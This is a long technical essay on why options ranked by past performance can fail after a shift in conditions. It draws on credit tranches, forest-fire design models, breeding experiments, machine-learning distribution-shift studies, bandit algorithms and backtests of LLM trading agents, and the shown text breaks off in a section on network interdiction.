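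In their 2008 draft, Coval and colleagues proved that, for a given probability of default, the cheapest security to supply is one that defaults only in the worst economic conditions. An issuer that wants to meet a rating at the lowest cost should therefore concentrate all the defaults in those conditions. Investors who look only at ratings may then pay too much.

They tested this on tranches of an index covering the debt of 125 US companies with good credit ratings, using daily prices from September 2004 to September 2007. They used the prices of five-year S&P 500 options to work out what investors could earn for bearing the same risk elsewhere. By this measure, the tranche that absorbed losses between 7% and 10% of the pool should have paid more than three times its actual yield above the risk-free rate, and the tranche between 10% and 15% about four times. The tranches were still overpriced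 when they excluded any five-year market fall of more than 60%, so the result did not depend only on unprecedented disasters.

The tranches paid slightly more than ordinary corporate bonds with similar expected losses, so they looked like a bargain to a buyer who compared them only with those bonds.

Other economists dispute the mispricing. Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang (2010), in *On the Relative Pricing of long Maturity S&P 500 Index Options*, fitted a model to a fuller set of prices, including those that reveal when investors expected defaults. Their model matched tranche prices well before and during the financial crisis. Seo and Wachter (2016), in *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?*, examined whether a changing probability of economic disaster could explain the prices. These papers cast doubt on whether buyers were underpaid, but not on their exposure. Seo and Wachter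 also describe senior tranches as essentially put options that pay out only after a very large fall, so the tranches' owners were in much the same position as investors in Lo's fund.

### Records that already contain shocks

A planner is less likely to favor exposed sites if the record includes bad periods. Suppose office attendance was at 1 in most past periods and at −2 in a share *s* of them. A site's past score is its average over all the periods, so *f*₀ = 1 − 3*s*. If one period in ten was bad, *f*₀ is 0.7. If attendance then fell to −2 for good, the winner among 100 sites would have an expected value of −0.82, compared with −1.77 if the record contained no bad periods. If more than one period in six was bad, the winner would do better than a random site even after this change. If more than one in three was bad, the planner would favor sites that gain when offices empty.

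A planner whose data come entirely from a slump, with *f*₀ = −1, would instead favor suburban sites. If attendance later rose above 1, its users would do worse than they would with randomly chosen sites.

Animal and plant breeders have studied the same problem for decades, because an animal that grows fastest on good feed may do badly on poor feed. *Selection in different environments* (Falconer, 1990) reviews experiments on mice, pigs, flour beetles and a fungus. Researchers bred from the individuals with the highest values of a trait, such as growth, in either a good or a bad environment, then measured the offspring lines in both. A line's sensitivity is the difference between its two results, relative to the difference before selection. It corresponds to exposure in the café model.

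In 13 comparisons of selection for higher values, selection in the good environment raised sensitivity in 12. Selection in the bad environment lowered it in only seven, so choosing options by their record in bad conditions may not yield sturdy ones. Still, in all 13 comparisons, selection in the bad environment left the line less sensitive than selection in the good environment did. Falconer could not tell whether the exceptions were real or due to errors in the estimates.

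Falconer also calculated how much of the improvement in the good environment came from better average performance across both environments. The share ranged from 49% to 99%, and greater sensitivity accounted for the rest. By comparison, the café model's assumption that exposure accounts for half of the winner's score is pessimistic. But Falconer's lines went through several generations of selection, while a planner usually picks from a fixed set of options, so the numbers are only a loose guide.

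### Quality that comes from resilience

The features that make an option good can also protect it from a shock. A café site with varied customers may do well on ordinary days and also cope better when the offices empty. In the model, *q* and *b* are then negatively correlated.

A negative correlation does not necessarily protect the planner's users. The expected exposure of the winner depends on

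cov(*b*, *V*) = cov(*q*, *b*) + *f*₀ var(*b*),

and the second term is positive whenever past conditions were good. If quality and exposure vary equally and *f*₀ = 1, the sum stays positive unless the correlation is exactly −1. With a correlation of −0.5, the winner among 100 sites still has an expected exposure of 1.25, and it is still worse than a random site if *f*₁ = −2.

Kolmodin and Bijma (2004), in *Response to mass selection when the genotype by environment interaction is modelled*, derived the point at which selection stops changing exposure, using the same linear model for farm animals. In the café notation, it is

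*f*₀ = −*r* × (standard deviation of *q*) / (standard deviation of *b*),

where *r* is the correlation between quality and exposure. If *r* is −0.5 and the standard deviations are equal, the winner's exposure is above average when *f*₀ is more than 0.5 and below average when it is less. Suppose past attendance was only slightly above normal, at 0.25. The winner among 100 sites then has an expected quality of 2.43 and an expected exposure of −0.70. If attendance falls to −2, its value rises from 2.26 to 3.82. This planner has picked a site that gains from the shock, without looking for one.

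In Falconer's data, the correlation between an animal's average performance and its sensitivity is sometimes negative and sometimes positive. It was between −0.17 and −0.49 in three mouse experiments, so the better animals tended to be less sensitive. In five comparisons of flour beetles, it was between 0.13 and 0.73. Two of the three mouse experiments involved selection, and breeding from the fastest growers on a normal diet raised sensitivity in all four lines despite the negative correlation. The formula allows this when past conditions are good enough.

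The correlation between performance and environmental sensitivity also varies among farmed animals. *Genetics of Growth Reaction Norms in Farmed Rainbow Trout* reports that the fastest-growing fish were more sensitive to their environment, and that the sires with the least sensitive offspring had low growth in every environment. *Different selection practices affect the environmental sensitivity of beef cattle* reports mixed results across three breeding lines, with sensitivity for one trait falling in two lines and rising in the third, and sensitivity for another trait rising in all three. A planner therefore can't assume the correlation is positive or negative, and has to estimate it for the options being ranked.

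That estimate depends on which conditions count as normal. Kolmodin and Bijma point out that moving the zero point of *f* changes the correlation between level and slope, and can even remove it, although the animals stay the same. A more robust test is to compare the options' performance under two conditions. In the café model, the winner beats a random site after the change as long as past scores and future values are positively correlated across sites. Machine-learning researchers can measure this correlation directly by testing many models on both old and new data.

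*Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock* describes the ideal animal for breeders as one that performs well and has little sensitivity to its environment. A planner that looks only at past scores will seldom find an option like that when exposure has raised those scores. In the original café model, a site with no exposure would need a quality of 3.55 to match the average winner among 100 sites, and only about one site in 5,000 is that good.

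## Why do designs tuned to past disturbances fail against new ones?

In the café model, each site's exposure is given. In many systems, though, people decide how exposed each part is by choosing which parts to protect. They usually protect the parts that have had trouble before, like the tunnel operator who installed pumps after a flood.

In 1998 the physicist Carlson and the control engineer Doyle proposed a simple model of this failure in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. The title is their name for the state of a system that designers or natural selection have shaped to perform well under a known pattern of disturbances. They argued that such a system handles those disturbances very well but is extremely sensitive to unexpected ones and to small design flaws.

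### A forest with firebreaks

The model is a forest on a square grid, where each cell either holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid. If it lands on a tree, the fire spreads through every connected tree and stops at empty cells. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards, averaged over the places where the spark might land. The designer knows how likely a spark is in each cell, for instance from past fires, and decides where to plant.

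Planting more trees can produce more timber but also larger fires. If the designer plants at random, the yield peaks when trees fill about 59% of a large grid. At higher densities a single connected cluster spans the forest, and one spark can burn all of it.

Deliberate planting does much better. Carlson and Doyle started with an empty 32-by-32 grid and added trees one at a time, each in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. The chance of a spark followed the tail of a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve and was highest in one corner. This produced compact patches of trees separated by thin lines of empty cells, with yields above 0.9. The patches were smaller where sparks were more common.

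The designer in this example is confident that a spark is more than a billion billion times more likely in one corner than in the opposite one, as Carlson and Doyle's formula implies. The rule of three implies that no fire record of realistic length could establish such odds.

### Why the largest patches lie where sparks were rarest

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out how large the patches should be. Let the whole forest have an area of 1, let *p* be the density of spark probability at some place, and let *s* be the area of the patch there. A spark at that place burns an area *s*, so the expected loss per unit of land is *p* × *s*. Smaller patches reduce this loss but need more firebreaks. The boundary of a patch grows with √*s*, so the firebreak needed per unit of land grows with √*s* / *s*, or 1/√*s*. At each place the designer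 therefore minimizes

*p s* + 2*k* / √*s*,

where *k* depends on the cost of firebreaks and the shape of the patches. Setting the derivative with respect to *s* to zero gives *p* = *k* / *s*^(3/2), or

*s* = (*k* / *p*)^(2/3).

Patch area varies as spark probability to the power −2/3. Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the patches should be 100 times larger.

This design is right if sparks keep landing in the same pattern. Suppose sparks are 1,000 times more likely in the western half of a forest than in the eastern half, and each western patch covers 0.1% of the forest. Each eastern patch then covers 10%, so the west has 500 patches and the east has five. The table compares this forest with one that has the same total length of firebreak but equal-sized patches.

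| Where the spark may land | Expected share burned, tuned forest | Expected share burned, equal patches |
|---|---|---|
| As in the past | 0.11% | 0.33% |
| Anywhere with equal probability | 5% | 0.33% |
| East and west swapped | 10% | 0.33% |

Tuning cuts the expected loss by two-thirds under the old pattern, but if the sparks move east, the tuned forest loses 30 times as much as the forest with equal patches. Tuning is worth the risk as long as the chance of such a shift is below about 2%. Even after the shift, the tuned forest yields about 90%, far more than random planting could, so it is fragile only in comparison with other careful designs.

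Carlson and Doyle report a similar reversal when uniform sparks hit a forest tuned to Gaussian ones. The frequency of fires then increases in proportion to their size, because a patch's chance of burning is proportional to its area. In the two-part forest, an eastern patch goes from a tenth as likely to burn as a western one to 100 times as likely.

Suppose that 1,000 families each want a cabin in this forest, and a planner recommends the half with the better fire record. A cabin burns if the spark lands anywhere in its patch. Under the old pattern the chance is 0.2% in the west and 0.02% in the east, so the planner sends everyone east. But the east is the least protected land, with only five patches. If the sparks then move there, each cabin has a 20% chance of burning, and about 200 cabins burn in the same fire.

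This result depends on how much the firebreaks protect the west. The designer's rule makes western patches smaller, but not small enough to make the west as safe as the east. If the designer had built enough firebreaks in the west that it burned less often than the east, the planner would have sent the families there, and they would have been in small patches when the sparks moved.

A tuned forest is also sensitive to construction errors. If a single tree grows in a firebreak, fire can pass through it into the next patch. In a forest planted at random, one extra tree barely changes the pattern of fires. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly deal with such risks by accepting less than the highest possible yield.

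### When the record is too short

A design can also fail without any change in the sparks, if the designer has seen too few of them. *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* (Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, 2002) uses the forest as a model of evolution. In the model, 1,000 small forests compete, each on a 16-by-16 grid. In every generation each forest produces two copies, with occasional random changes, and only the highest-scoring forests survive. The "hares" are scored on the trees left after one spark, and the "tortoises" on the average yield over all possible sparks.

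The hares lost their barriers in the corner where sparks were rare, which left room for more trees. For long periods the hares held nearly all the places, and the tortoises survived only because the experiment reserved 50 places for each type. When a spark landed in the rare corner, the hares fell back to their 50 reserved places and the tortoises spread, until the hares took over again. In runs without reserved places, hares that won the early competition eventually died out, while tortoises that won it lasted indefinitely.

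In most generations, a planner that ranked these forests by their latest yield would have picked a hare. Like Lo's crash-insurance fund, the hares did well because the event that would ruin them had not happened. Competition makes the problem worse, because forests that drop their unused barriers displace those that keep them.

The tortoises too had most of their barriers where sparks were common, but they survived because they were scored on the true spark distribution, which never changed. Zhou and colleagues also evolved some forests under uniform sparks. These "generalists" developed a roughly even grid of barriers and almost never suffered a large loss. Where most sparks fell in one area, they were safe but yielded less than the specialists until a rare spark came.

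### A designer who fears large fires

Newman and colleagues think that maximizing the average yield is a mistake even when the sparks behave as expected, because it allows disastrous fires too often. Their alternative is a risk-averse designer, who maximizes the average of

(1 − *s*)^*α* / *α*

instead of the average of 1 − *s*. Setting *α* to 1 gives the original model, and lower values put more weight on large losses. With *α* = −3, for example, a fire that burns half the forest counts as about 19 times as bad as one that burns a tenth, instead of five times as bad.

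Newman and colleagues simulated this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with Gaussian sparks. The mean yield was 0.904 for the original designer, 0.900 with *α* = −3 and 0.888 with *α* = −5. The more cautious design, with *α* = −5, raises the total loss to fires and firebreaks from 9.6% of the forest to 11.2%, an increase of about a sixth. They add that the drop in yield could be larger in other models.

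They conjecture that the risk-averse forest would also withstand changes in the spark pattern better, because its largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this. Their formula suggests that the benefit could be modest. For a risk-averse designer, the best patch size satisfies

*p* *s*^(3/2) = *λ* (1 − *s*)^(1 − *α*),

where *λ* is a constant set by the amount of firebreak available. The last factor is close to one unless a patch covers a sizeable part of the forest, so risk aversion mainly shrinks the very largest patches. In the two-part forest, with *α* = −3 and the western patches left as they were, each eastern patch would shrink from 10% of the forest to about 8%. A move of the sparks to the east would still be very costly.

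Doubt about the sparks themselves has a larger effect. Suppose the designer allows for a 1% chance that east and west will swap, and rearranges the same length of firebreak accordingly. Each eastern patch then covers only 2.5% of the forest, so the loss after a swap falls from 10% to 2.5%. The expected loss under the old spark pattern rises from 0.11% to 0.13%. This rise is small because the original design had almost no firebreaks in the east, where the first few do the most good, but the designer can hedge this way only if they have thought of a swap.

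### A forest with many owners

No single designer controls most large systems. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) models a forest of 128 by 128 cells divided into equal squares, each with its own owner. The number of owners ranged from one to 16,384 (one per cell). Each owner tried to maximize their number of surviving trees minus their planting costs. The simulation let owners repeatedly adjust to one another to approximate a state in which none could do better by changing only their own plan.

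With one owner, most firebreaks were near the corner where lightning usually struck. With four owners, those whose squares were struck less often built firebreaks too, because a fire could spread from a neighbor's land. With 16 owners, the firebreaks were spread almost evenly, and their placement depended little on where lightning struck.

Vorobeychik and colleagues then moved the center of the lightning to random places. The change harmed forests with 16 to 1,024 owners clearly less than the forest with one owner. Under the original lightning, the owners' combined welfare stayed fairly close to the best possible with fewer than about 256 owners. Forests with about 16 to 256 owners therefore gave up little welfare under the original lightning and withstood the change better.

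The owners built firebreaks to protect themselves from one another's fires. The same firebreaks also worked against lightning in new places, though none of them had planned for that. A central designer had no reason to build those firebreaks, because they lowered the expected total yield.

Welfare fell much more sharply when the forest was divided among more than 256 owners, especially if planting was free. An owner with a single cell gains nothing by leaving it empty, so with free planting everyone plants and one spark burns the whole forest. Large fires also became more common as the number of owners grew, even when the pattern of lightning stayed the same.

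### How well the model fits real forests

Carlson and Doyle wrote that their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". For example, real forests have far more large fires, relative to small ones, than the model predicts. Newman and colleagues calculated that the number of fires above a given size should fall as that size to the power −3/2, so fires above a size 100 times larger should be 1,000 times rarer. In records of real fires the power is about −1/2, which makes them only about 10 times rarer.

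Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* (2005), traced the mismatch to an assumption that firebreaks are packed closely together. They knew of no clear real-world example of the −3/2 pattern. A simpler version of the theory, which leaves out the map and divides limited protection among types of event, predicts the −1/2 pattern. Moritz, Morais and colleagues, in *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (2005), found that this version closely fitted several fire records, including one of 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service lands and one of about 800 fires in California's Los Padres National Forest, where the 15 largest fires accounted for half the area burned.

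A good fit to fire sizes is weak evidence that the theory identifies the right cause. *Re-inventing Willis* (2006), a critical review of explanations for power laws, objects that Carlson and Doyle's generalized theory obtains its power law only by assuming three other power laws, which the review considers senseless for a forest. In the version that Moritz and colleagues used, events differ only in likelihood, so fire size varies only with how much protection each type of event received. Real fires also differ in wind, terrain and vegetation. Moritz and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in a natural ecosystem clearly corresponds to the protection budget and that the closest real analogy is a managed forest.

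The argument about fragility does not depend on which prediction of fire sizes is right. Apart from a cutoff for small fires, both versions divide protection so that the loss from an event varies as its past probability to the power −2/3. The argument does require protection to be scarce. Manning and colleagues point out that in a very large version of the original grid, firebreaks take up almost no land, so an even grid of them would prevent nearly all losses wherever the sparks landed. A designer would then have no need to give less protection to places that have been safe so far.

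*Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* (2006) applies the same idea to the immune system. It models aging as the gradual replacement of unspecialized immune cells by memory cells tuned to past infections. The modeled body gets better at handling common infections but worse at handling rare ones, even if none of its cells deteriorate. This result comes from a model, and the paper notes that deterioration may also help weaken immunity in old age.

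In real fire planning, people choose which disturbances to design for. *An optimization model to prioritize fuel treatments within a landscape fuel break network* (2024) tested 120 versions of a planning model for Southern California, where crews clear strips of vegetation to help stop fires. Some versions left out the largest 20% of fires, because strong wind and heat make the strips less effective and the work around them unsafe. Leaving out extreme events can therefore be sensible when the budget is limited and protection would do little against them. But in the tuned forest, a few more firebreaks in the east would have worked, and the designer left them out only because sparks had been rare there.

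## Do the best performers on past data do worse after a shift?

In the café and forest models, the modeler chooses how conditions will change. Machine learning researchers can run a test with real data by training thousands of models on the same examples and scoring each one twice, once on new examples of the same kind and once on examples gathered under different conditions. If optimizing on past data generally favored fragile options, the models that score best on the familiar kind of example should tend to do badly on the shifted data.

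### The ranking usually survives

Most of the evidence suggests that the best performers on past data also do better than others after a shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 models, most of them image classifiers, ranging from modern neural networks to older methods such as logistic regression. Accuracy usually fell on the shifted data, but so regularly that the ranking hardly changed. The table gives R², the share of the variation in scores on shifted data that a straight-line fit to the scores on familiar data accounts for. Miller and colleagues first rescaled the scores to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%.

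| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Small photos of ten kinds of object | A new collection of similar photos | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, a large photo collection | A new collection of similar photos | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 0.88 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 0.54 |
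| Small photos of ten kinds of object | Similar photos with random noise added | 0.44 |

The satellite images are closest to a planner's problem, because the shifted data come from later years.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Suppose each example consists of thousands of measurements, and each model gives them different weights. The shift moves the data in a random direction that has nothing to do with the models. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction a given model relies on, so the shift affects every model in nearly the same way. They prove that for linear classifiers

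Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (*α* / *γ*) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, *α* is the factor by which the gap between the two classes changes, and *γ* is the factor by which the noise changes. If the gap shrinks to 70% of its old size and the noise stays the same, a model with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5%, one with 90% falls to 81.5%, and one with 60% falls to 57%. The 95% model is fragile compared with the 60% model, because it loses 7.5 points instead of 3, but it is still by far the better choice.

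In terms of the café model, these classifiers differ in quality but barely in their exposure to this change. The proof no longer works if someone who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift to hurt them.

Methods designed to cope with shifts have also struggled to beat ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on past data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets that each cover several conditions. Ordinary training matched the best results when it was carefully implemented.

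### Where the ranking breaks down

Miller and colleagues also found a clear exception in models that detect tumors in images of breast cancer tissue. The shifted images came from a new hospital with its own staining and scanning methods. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. Past scores would have been almost useless to a planner choosing among these models.

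Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at the same images in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting values and retrained the last layer of each many times, using from one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all the networks, further training raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The differences in accuracy on the familiar hospitals were small, so they also trained about 24,000 models with a method that pushes models to rely on different features of the images. These models covered a wider range of scores, and the trade-off among them was obvious.

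Teney and colleagues found similar reversals, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. They also showed how earlier studies could have missed them. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared. Studies that discard every model without a top score on familiar data can also miss reversals, because they discard the models that might have done better after the shift. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common reversals are.

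The cause is usually a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts well only under the training conditions. Suppose a model can use cell shape and stain color to recognize tumors. Each feature is a number that averages +1 for tumors and −1 for healthy tissue, with independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one. One model uses only shape, and another adds the two numbers. At a new hospital, shape is as informative as before, but color may not be.

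| Strength of the color clue at the new hospital | Accuracy using shape and color | Accuracy using shape only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 92% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 84% |
| 0 | 76% | 84% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50% | 84% |

The model that uses both clues stays ahead as long as the color keeps more than 41% of its old strength. So relying on a spurious feature can be the right choice if the shift is mild. The old data give no reason to ignore the color, because it adds eight points of accuracy. More data from the same hospitals wouldn't help either, since color and tumors would be just as closely linked.

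Teney and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simple linear model, in which adding a spurious feature reduces the error on familiar data but increases it on shifted data if the shift is large enough. They therefore expect the ranking of models to hold under small shifts, though it may reverse under larger ones. After an extreme shift no model does well, so the planner's choice hardly matters.

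Models can rely on spurious features even when better ones are available. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that this can happen even with simple classifiers in easy tasks where one would expect them to succeed.

### What an average can hide

A ranking can also hold for the shifted data as a whole but fail for some of the people in it. Suppose the model that scores higher on familiar data is 5 points better than its rival for 80% of new patients and 10 points worse for the other 20%. It looks like the safe choice for everyone because it is 2 points better on average.

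Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that this often explains the straight lines in earlier studies. Their method, OODSelect, searches the shifted data for groups of examples where the usual relationship doesn't hold. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models and looked for examples that the models that scored best on familiar data tended to get wrong. The researchers separated out examples that were simply hard to classify.

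A search like this will always find some examples on which good models fail. These groups of examples are a concern only if their members share something that would recur in new data. Salaudeen and colleagues report that they do, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

*The Geometry of Logic* (2026) describes three versions of a neural network with average errors of 1.8, 6.2 and 12.7 on familiar inputs. On shifted inputs, their errors were 11,916, 11,817 and 8,471, so their ranking was reversed. The version with an error of 6.2 had learned to rely on the size of a number when it should have followed a true-or-false flag. The paper singles out these versions because they failed, so they show how severe a reversal can be but not how common reversals are.

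*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) is more systematic. It trained several types of network on ten kinds of object and measured how useful their learned features were for recognizing other kinds. Conventional measures on the familiar objects predicted that usefulness only weakly, while some measures of how the networks arrange images internally predicted it better. One possible reason for the weak prediction is that the networks' accuracies on the familiar objects all lay between 88% and 95%. When candidates are that close, a small difference in exposure to the shift can change their order.

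### Learning algorithms with no margin for error

The classifiers above finish learning before the conditions change. A planner can also learn while it serves users, by trying options and recording the results. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. For example, a navigation app might choose between two roads on each of 10,000 trips without knowing at first which is faster. Its regret is the total time users lose when it picks the slower one.

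Fan and Glynn (2024), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms that make average regret as low as theory allows. One of them, KL-UCB, gives each road a score equal to its average result so far plus an allowance for uncertainty, and picks the road with the higher score. If results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of *σ*, the allowance after *n* tries of a road is about

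*σ* √(2 log *T* / *n*),

where *T* is the total number of trips. If the roads differ by one standard deviation, the theory predicts that the app will use the slower road about 2 log *T* times on average, or 18 times in 10,000 trips.

Occasionally it does much worse. If the faster road happens to have a few very bad trips at the start, its score drops below the slower road's, and the app almost stops using it. The app then collects too little data to discover its mistake. For this to happen, the road's average has to fall short of its true value by at least the allowance. In a long run of trips, the chance of this is roughly

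exp[−*n* × (allowance)² / (2*σ*²)] = exp(−log *T*) = 1/*T*.

The opposite mistake, overrating the slower road, is much less dangerous. The app would keep using that road, so the road would stay overrated only if thousands of trips happened to be unusually good.

Fan and Glynn prove that, for most continuous distributions of results, if an algorithm achieves the lowest average regret, the chance that its regret exceeds *x* falls only about as fast as 1/*x*. Regret ten times larger is therefore only about ten times less likely. This is the heaviest tail that still allows average regret to grow as slowly as log *T*, so even a small error in the algorithm's assumptions can make average regret grow faster.

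If the true variance is twice what the designer assumed, the allowance is too small, and the chance of getting stuck on the slower road falls only as 1/√*T*. Average regret then grows roughly with √*T* instead of log *T*. Going from 10,000 trips to a million would multiply it by ten, compared with a 50% rise under the designer's assumptions. Any underestimate of the variance causes a similar problem.

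Bad trips that come in runs have a similar effect. If each result carries over a fraction *β* of the previous one's deviation from average, the chance of getting stuck falls no faster than *T* to the power −(1 − *β*)/(1 + *β*). With *β* = 0.2 the power is −2/3, even if the designer has the variance right. Roadworks and bad weather often last for several days, so an app could easily err by treating every trip as independent.

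The remedy is to explore more. If the designer replaces log *T* with (1 + *b*) log *T* in the allowance, the chance of getting stuck falls at least as fast as *T* to the power −(1 + *b*). For normally distributed results, average regret still grows logarithmically as long as the true variance is at most 1 + *b* times the assumed one. However, regret under ordinary conditions is 1 + *b* times as large. With *b* = 1, the app would use the slower road about 37 times in 10,000 trips instead of 18. Those extra trips seem a small sacrifice for protection against a doubling of the variance.

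Neither road changes in this example, so it isn't direct evidence about regime change. The app goes wrong by abandoning a good road, not by choosing one that is vulnerable to change. But an algorithm that rarely retries a rejected road would also be slow to detect if that road later became the faster one.

### Trading agents in good years and bad

Several research groups have built language-model agents that read news and prices and decide each day whether to buy, hold or sell a stock. The groups evaluate these agents with backtests, which simulate trading on past data, and the backtests have often been very short. FinMem's covered five stocks over six months, and TradingAgents' covered three stocks over three months.

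In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a more demanding test called FINSABER. They first repeated FinMem's original backtest, for which its developers had reported a 62% return on Tesla stock over about six months. In the new runs, FinMem returned 20% with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 5% with the larger GPT-4o. Both results still beat simply holding Tesla, which lost 20%.

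They then ran FinMem and a third agent, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. They drew stocks from historical S&P 500 lists and included companies that were later delisted, since leaving out failures makes any strategy look better. On randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Neither agent showed statistically significant skill beyond its exposure to the market.

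On stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent earned 14% a year, more than any other strategy. But its Sharpe ratio was 0.10, compared with 0.38 for buying and holding the same stocks. A planner that ranked strategies by return alone would have picked FinAgent.

Li, Kim and colleagues also sorted calendar years by the return on the S&P 500. Bull years had gains of at least 20% and bear years had losses of at least 20%.

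| Strategy | Sharpe ratio in bull years | Sharpe ratio in bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

The three strategies are in the same order in both regimes, much like Miller's image classifiers. The agents were poor in good years and worse in bad ones, so their problem was low quality more than a hidden exposure. (The paper's text says that FinAgent halved buy-and-hold's shortfall in bear years, but these figures show that it did slightly worse.)

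Exposure does matter if the comparison includes simpler methods. No active strategy beat buying and holding in bull years, so a planner with data only from those years would have recommended buying and holding. That strategy lost money in bear years, while three simple strategies with lower bull-year scores still had positive Sharpe ratios. One of them was ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. The evidence for this reversal is thin because only 2008 clearly qualifies as a bear year in this period, so the result probably comes from a single crash.

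### Memory of the test period

Language models create another difficulty for backtests. GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023 and includes articles about which stocks had gone up and why, so an agent may be recalling 2021 prices rather than predicting them. FINSABER can't rule this out, but any leaked information should have helped the agents, and they still lost to buying and holding.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, tried to measure the leak. They ran five agents, all using GPT-4o, on large US technology stocks in the middle of 2021, which GPT-4o's training data covered, and in the second half of 2024, which it did not. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods, 13.8% and 13.4%. In the later period, the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

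Other tests support memory as the explanation. When Li, Zeng and colleagues altered the agents' information, for instance by removing important events or replacing the price history with random movements, 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. Three leading language models also scored at least 85% on each type of question in a quiz about past prices and market events. When the researchers trained two smaller models on historical financial data, the models' accuracy on the period it covered rose from a little over 50% to more than 70%, but their accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth.

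Leaked knowledge and sensitivity to a regime can both make an agent do worse in a later period, but they call for different remedies. An agent that relied on memory had little skill, so it would do worse later even if the market never changed, whereas an agent with a sound strategy that depends on the regime may be worth using until the regime ends. Shrinking the scores toward the average wouldn't correct for memory, because the leak isn't random noise and can inflate some agents' scores more than others'.

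*Profit Mirage* separates the two only partly. Conditions can differ even when market returns are equal. For example, US interest rates were close to zero in 2021 and above 4% in late 2024. Both periods also fall in bull years, so they don't show how the agents would perform in a crash. To isolate sensitivity to regime, researchers would have to test agents in both rising and falling markets after the model's training cutoff. The paper's results may not apply to current agents, because newer models have long overtaken GPT-4o. The backtests also treat each agent as a lone trader, so they don't show what happens when many similar agents trade in the same market.

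### When to trust a past ranking

A past ranking is most reliable when the scores are far apart and the change has little to do with what made the top options good. The leading model then usually stays ahead, even if it loses accuracy. Small differences in past scores are a much weaker guide. Among the tumor detectors with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, a planner would have done better to ignore the small differences in accuracy and compare how the detectors performed under varied conditions.

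Past data often allow such a check. *MOTIF* (2026), a method for predicting the properties of materials, sorts its data into groups. It leaves out each group in turn, trains on the rest and measures the error on the group left out. It accepts a candidate way of classifying materials only if the candidate reduces the average error below a baseline's. If none does, it uses the baseline. A planner could do the same with routes or investments by leaving out one season or one recession at a time.

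In the tumor example, leaving a hospital out would expose the color clue if the past hospitals had used different stains, but not if they had all used the same one.

Once conditions begin to change, the planner can compare models on new data before it knows the right answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) evaluated ways to do this, including one based on how often models agree. Agreement ranked performance well on two shifted datasets, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98. But models that all rely on stain color would also agree at the new hospital, because they would make the same mistakes.

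## What does network interdiction show about the links everyone uses?

Miller and colleagues' proof that rankings survive a shift holds only if nobody chose the shift to hurt the models, as an attacker would. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2018) cites a 1955 RAND report to the US Air Force on the Soviet railways as perhaps the earliest study of such an attacker. The field that grew out of this work, network interdiction, studies which links an attacker would remove to do a network the most harm.

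### The attacker's problem

In the version that Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest-Path Network Interdiction*, studied, users want the shortest route between two places. The attacker acts first and can hit at most *R* links. The users then see the damage and take the best route left. The attacker therefore solves

max over attacks *x* of [min over routes *P* of Σ (*c*ₖ + *d*ₖ*x*ₖ)],

where the sum runs over the links *k* on the route. Link *k* has length *c*ₖ, an attack adds a delay *d*ₖ, and *x*ₖ is 1 if the attacker hits the link and 0 otherwise. A very large delay amounts to removing the link.

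*Optimal Allocation of Protective Resources in Shortest-Path Networks* (Cappanera and Scaparra, 2008) gives an example network with seven junctions and ten links. Users travel from junction 1 to junction 7. The table shows the four shortest of the six possible routes.

| Route | No attack | Attack on link 1–2 | Attack on links 2–5 and 3–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2–4–3–6–7 | 45 | 60 | 95 |
| 1–2–5–7 | 47 | 62 | 107 |
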